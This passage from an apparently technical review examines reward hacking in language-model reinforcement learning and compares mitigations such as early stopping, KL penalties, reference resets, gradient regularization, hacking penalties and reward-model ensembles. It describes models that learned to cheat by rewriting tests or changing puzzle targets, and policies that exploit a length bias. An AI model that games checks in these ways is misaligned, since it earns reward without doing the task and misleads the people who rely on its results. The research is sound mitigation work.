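On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 0.50 before training to 0.07 at the end, so there is no sign of an early gain that a developer could have kept by stopping in time. The size of the early fall is uncertain because it was measured on only 84 questions. The 95% intervals are about 0.40 to 0.60 at step 15 and 0.24 to 0.44 at step 45, so the drop could be from 2 to 31 points if the two measurements are treated as independent. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one model and sampled its answers at random.

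The KL figures are probably not comparable with those from other experiments. If whole responses had diverged by only 0.0073 nats, the probability of a correct answer could have changed by at most $\sqrt{0.0073/2}$, or 6 percentage points. The measured drop was larger, so either chance exaggerated it or the logged figure was an average per token, as is common in training software of this kind. If it was a per-token average, a response of 150 tokens would have diverged by about 1 nat, a small but not negligible budget.

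The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than fits within the 256-token response limit. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or hit the token limit before it could answer. They suggest, but have not tested, asking for the answer first, capping the length reward and penalizing missing answers. None of these changes requires knowing the correct answers.

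In the idealized theory of early stopping, the best budget is zero if proxy and true reward are negatively correlated at the start. A score that depended almost entirely on length showed a hint of this before training, when it was already slightly lower for correct answers. A developer can check for the problem by collecting true scores for a sample of the starting policy's responses and seeing whether the proxy favours the better ones.

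### When the starting model already carries the exploit

Reinforcement learning can also amplify an exploit that the model learned earlier. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models must solve a puzzle by combining several numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model edits one file containing the puzzle and its solution, and another containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test or changing the target.

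Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these cheated. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Several then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

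Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried on this model. The length of the run was therefore not the underlying problem. Filtering needs an exact check of the true reward, but only once and on a fixed dataset. It would not protect every model, since two of the eight they tested learned to cheat without fine-tuning on these solutions. Khalifa and colleagues compared filtering with other interventions over a full run, but not with stopping at a well-chosen point.

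With the fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 solutions, models also began cheating later when 5% of the solutions involved cheating than when 10% or 20% did. A stopping time chosen using one dataset could therefore be too late for another.

### When training on one prompt affects another

Honest solutions and successful cheats earn the same proxy reward in this environment. An idealized policy follows an exponential path along which responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so cheating should stay rare on puzzles the model can solve. It should dominate only on puzzles the model cannot solve, where only cheating earns a reward. But real models share parameters across prompts, so what they learn on one puzzle can carry over to others.

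Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this spread in a network with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. The network solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, an automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the total number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

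An update raises the probability of a wrong answer on problems where the checker accepts it and lowers it where the checker rejects it. Suppose the checker accepts the answer on a fraction $u$ of problems, and the policy's average reward, which serves as the baseline, is $V$. If the wrong answer is equally likely on every problem and every problem influences the others equally, the net push is proportional to

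$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

With $V=0.5$, training suppresses a wrong answer that works on a tenth of the problems and amplifies one that works on all of them. Because $V$ rises during training, an exploit can grow at first and shrink later, so stopping early could leave it in place. The formula indicates a tendency rather than a threshold because it omits other influences that Li and colleagues found to be about as large.

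Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability the network gave to rewarded answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems shared one, the share averaged 16%, but it varied too much between runs to distinguish from the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the share for a common wrong answer rose by about 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, which is evidence that shared parameters caused the effect. At the two highest learning rates, however, training increased the share even for wrong answers accepted on only one problem.

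When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising the KL penalty weight to 0.3 kept training from reducing the wrong answers' share below its starting value and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Part of this loss probably reflects weaker learning overall, because at that weight the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28, so a correct answer that starts at 1% can reach at most 22%. Still, the experiment shows that staying close to the starting policy can preserve its mistakes.

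Fixing the checker can help more than limiting the training. In a version with both kinds of error, Li and colleagues removed either one wrong answer shared by all the problems or the same number of separate ones. Final accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the separate ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The reward was high in both cases, so monitoring it would not have revealed the difference. A developer needs to know which wrong answers the checker accepts and how often the model gives them. Wahi notes that hard constraints can also block an exploit more directly than regularization. In the number puzzle, one such constraint would be making the test file read-only.

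### Resetting the reference policy

The reference resets mentioned earlier let a policy move far from its starting point, but only in stages. Each stage runs for a fixed number of steps with a fairly strong KL penalty, measured from the policy at the start of that stage.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. On the comparison that the frontier test requires, gold reward at a given KL divergence, resets did better than any fixed penalty weight the researchers tried for a 1-billion-parameter policy. In another run, resets and a weaker fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Resets raised the share of summaries preferred to reference summaries by 8 to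 16 percentage points for three of four policies and made almost no difference for the fourth.

The paper attributes the gain to what happens late in each stage. Just after a reset, the proxy reward climbs quickly and its gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and small changes to the parameters affect the reward less. The reward model also becomes better at predicting the gold model's preferences among the policy's own responses. The next stage then starts from a region where the proxy is more accurate.

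The researchers trained models for 1,500 steps in total and varied the number of steps in each stage before a reset. Longer stages gave more gold reward for a given KL divergence. Shorter stages are therefore not always better, because a developer who ended each stage as soon as the proxy reward levelled off would miss later improvement. The result does not show that unlimited training is safe, since longer stages also meant fewer resets within the 1,500 steps. The method needs no new preference labels, but it takes many more training steps. The researchers used 200 steps per reset in most experiments because 400 took too much compute.

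### Penalizing steep gradients

Gradient regularization aims for the same effect more directly. It maximizes

$$\hat J(\theta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla \hat J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\hat J$ is the average proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update works as follows.

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm computes the ordinary reward gradient $g$.
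2. It shifts the parameters slightly to $\theta-\varepsilon g$ and computes the gradient $g'$ there, using the same responses.
3. It restores the original parameters and moves them along $g-\lambda\,(g-g')/\varepsilon$.

When the reward's slope is getting steeper in the direction of travel, $g$ is larger than $g'$, so the method shrinks the update and training slows. The update grows when the slope is levelling off. In the experiments, the gradient also grew when an unregularized policy began to hack its reward.

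The theoretical argument is that a tiny change in meaning should not make a good response bad, so a proxy that gives very different scores to two nearly identical responses must be wrong about at least one. The proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, neither of which describes a language model. The paper also acknowledges that the method may favour a flat region where the proxy is consistently wrong. For example, a reward model that gives slightly more credit for every extra sentence has no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

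The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, using policies of three sizes. They tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped each run early based on its win rate, the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano chose over reference responses. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preference labels for training the reward models.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
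|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| Early stopping alone | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

This comes closest to a comparison with a well-tuned stopping point, and gradient regularization did best at every size. The KL penalty also beat early stopping alone, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the two have similar effects. The results compare the quality each method reached when the developer could measure win rate and stop accordingly, without holding KL divergence fixed.

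The differences between the regularized methods are less certain. The researchers repeated the whole process only for the middle size, where gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularization in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

Gradient regularization requires no extra labels and little extra computing time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Developers still have to choose $\lambda$, and the choice in these experiments relied on measured win rates.

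Another experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems, using a small language model to judge its answers. The policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training. After a full training run, it solved 1.9% without regularization, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Stopping the unregularized run early would have avoided much of the drop in accuracy.

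### Penalizing detected hacking

A detector can be used to adjust the reward during training as well as to signal when to stop. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever a solution passed the test without solving the original puzzle. All three penalties reduced hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. True reward recovered and kept improving. Prompt instructions that forbade changing the tests also suppressed hacking, but they hurt honest performance, and the stricter version reduced true reward to zero.

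A partial penalty leaves some incentive to cheat. With a penalty of 0.75, a successful cheat earns 0.25, so it has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any puzzle the model solves less than a quarter of the time. A penalty of 1 would remove this incentive, but that amounts to training on the true reward. In this environment, the developer can apply a partial penalty without knowing the correct solution, because comparing the files before and after reveals any tampering, but few exploits are so easy to detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simple penalties based on imperfect detectors left most runs hacking, while better-designed penalties reduced hacking to its level before training in some cases.

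The penalty also helped on ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the share of apparently successful solutions that exploited the visible tests fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest one. Khalifa and colleagues did not compare these results with a run stopped at a well-tuned point, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a shorter run could have achieved.

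Another approach is to predict whether learning from an experience will lead to hacking, and to reject the experience if so. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that looking only one gradient step ahead does not reliably prevent hacking, and that forecasting further makes detection more reliable because the effects of a harmful update have more time to appear. The extra steps take more computation, and the method needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment to compare the forecast policies.

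### Combining several reward models

Comparing several reward models in an ensemble may reveal errors in the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trains five reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. The policy can maximize their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score. The second has the higher minimum score, 1.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from each average, because the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0, while the second's stays at 1.5.

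In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, prevented any visible overoptimization. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, ensembles raised the final gold reward by as much as 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

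Ensembles therefore let a policy train further with less restraint. They need no additional preference labels, but the developer has to train five reward models and run all of them on every response. In the main PPO comparison, each method used the KL penalty that gave it the best final gold reward after 3,000 steps. The methods were compared at that step, not at their individual peaks, so some of the ensembles' advantage may come from a smaller decline after the peak rather than a higher peak.

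More recent work questions whether disagreement is a good guide to error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each response and derives a single adjusted score from it for training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors. They attributed this partly to the models' similarity, since all were fine-tuned from the same language model.

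An ensemble helps less when its models make similar errors. If 80% of each model's error variance is common to all five and the rest is independent, averaging the scores removes only 16% of the variance. The common error remains after averaging and doesn't show up as disagreement between the models. The policy could therefore exploit a preference for longer answers that all five models learned from the same labels.
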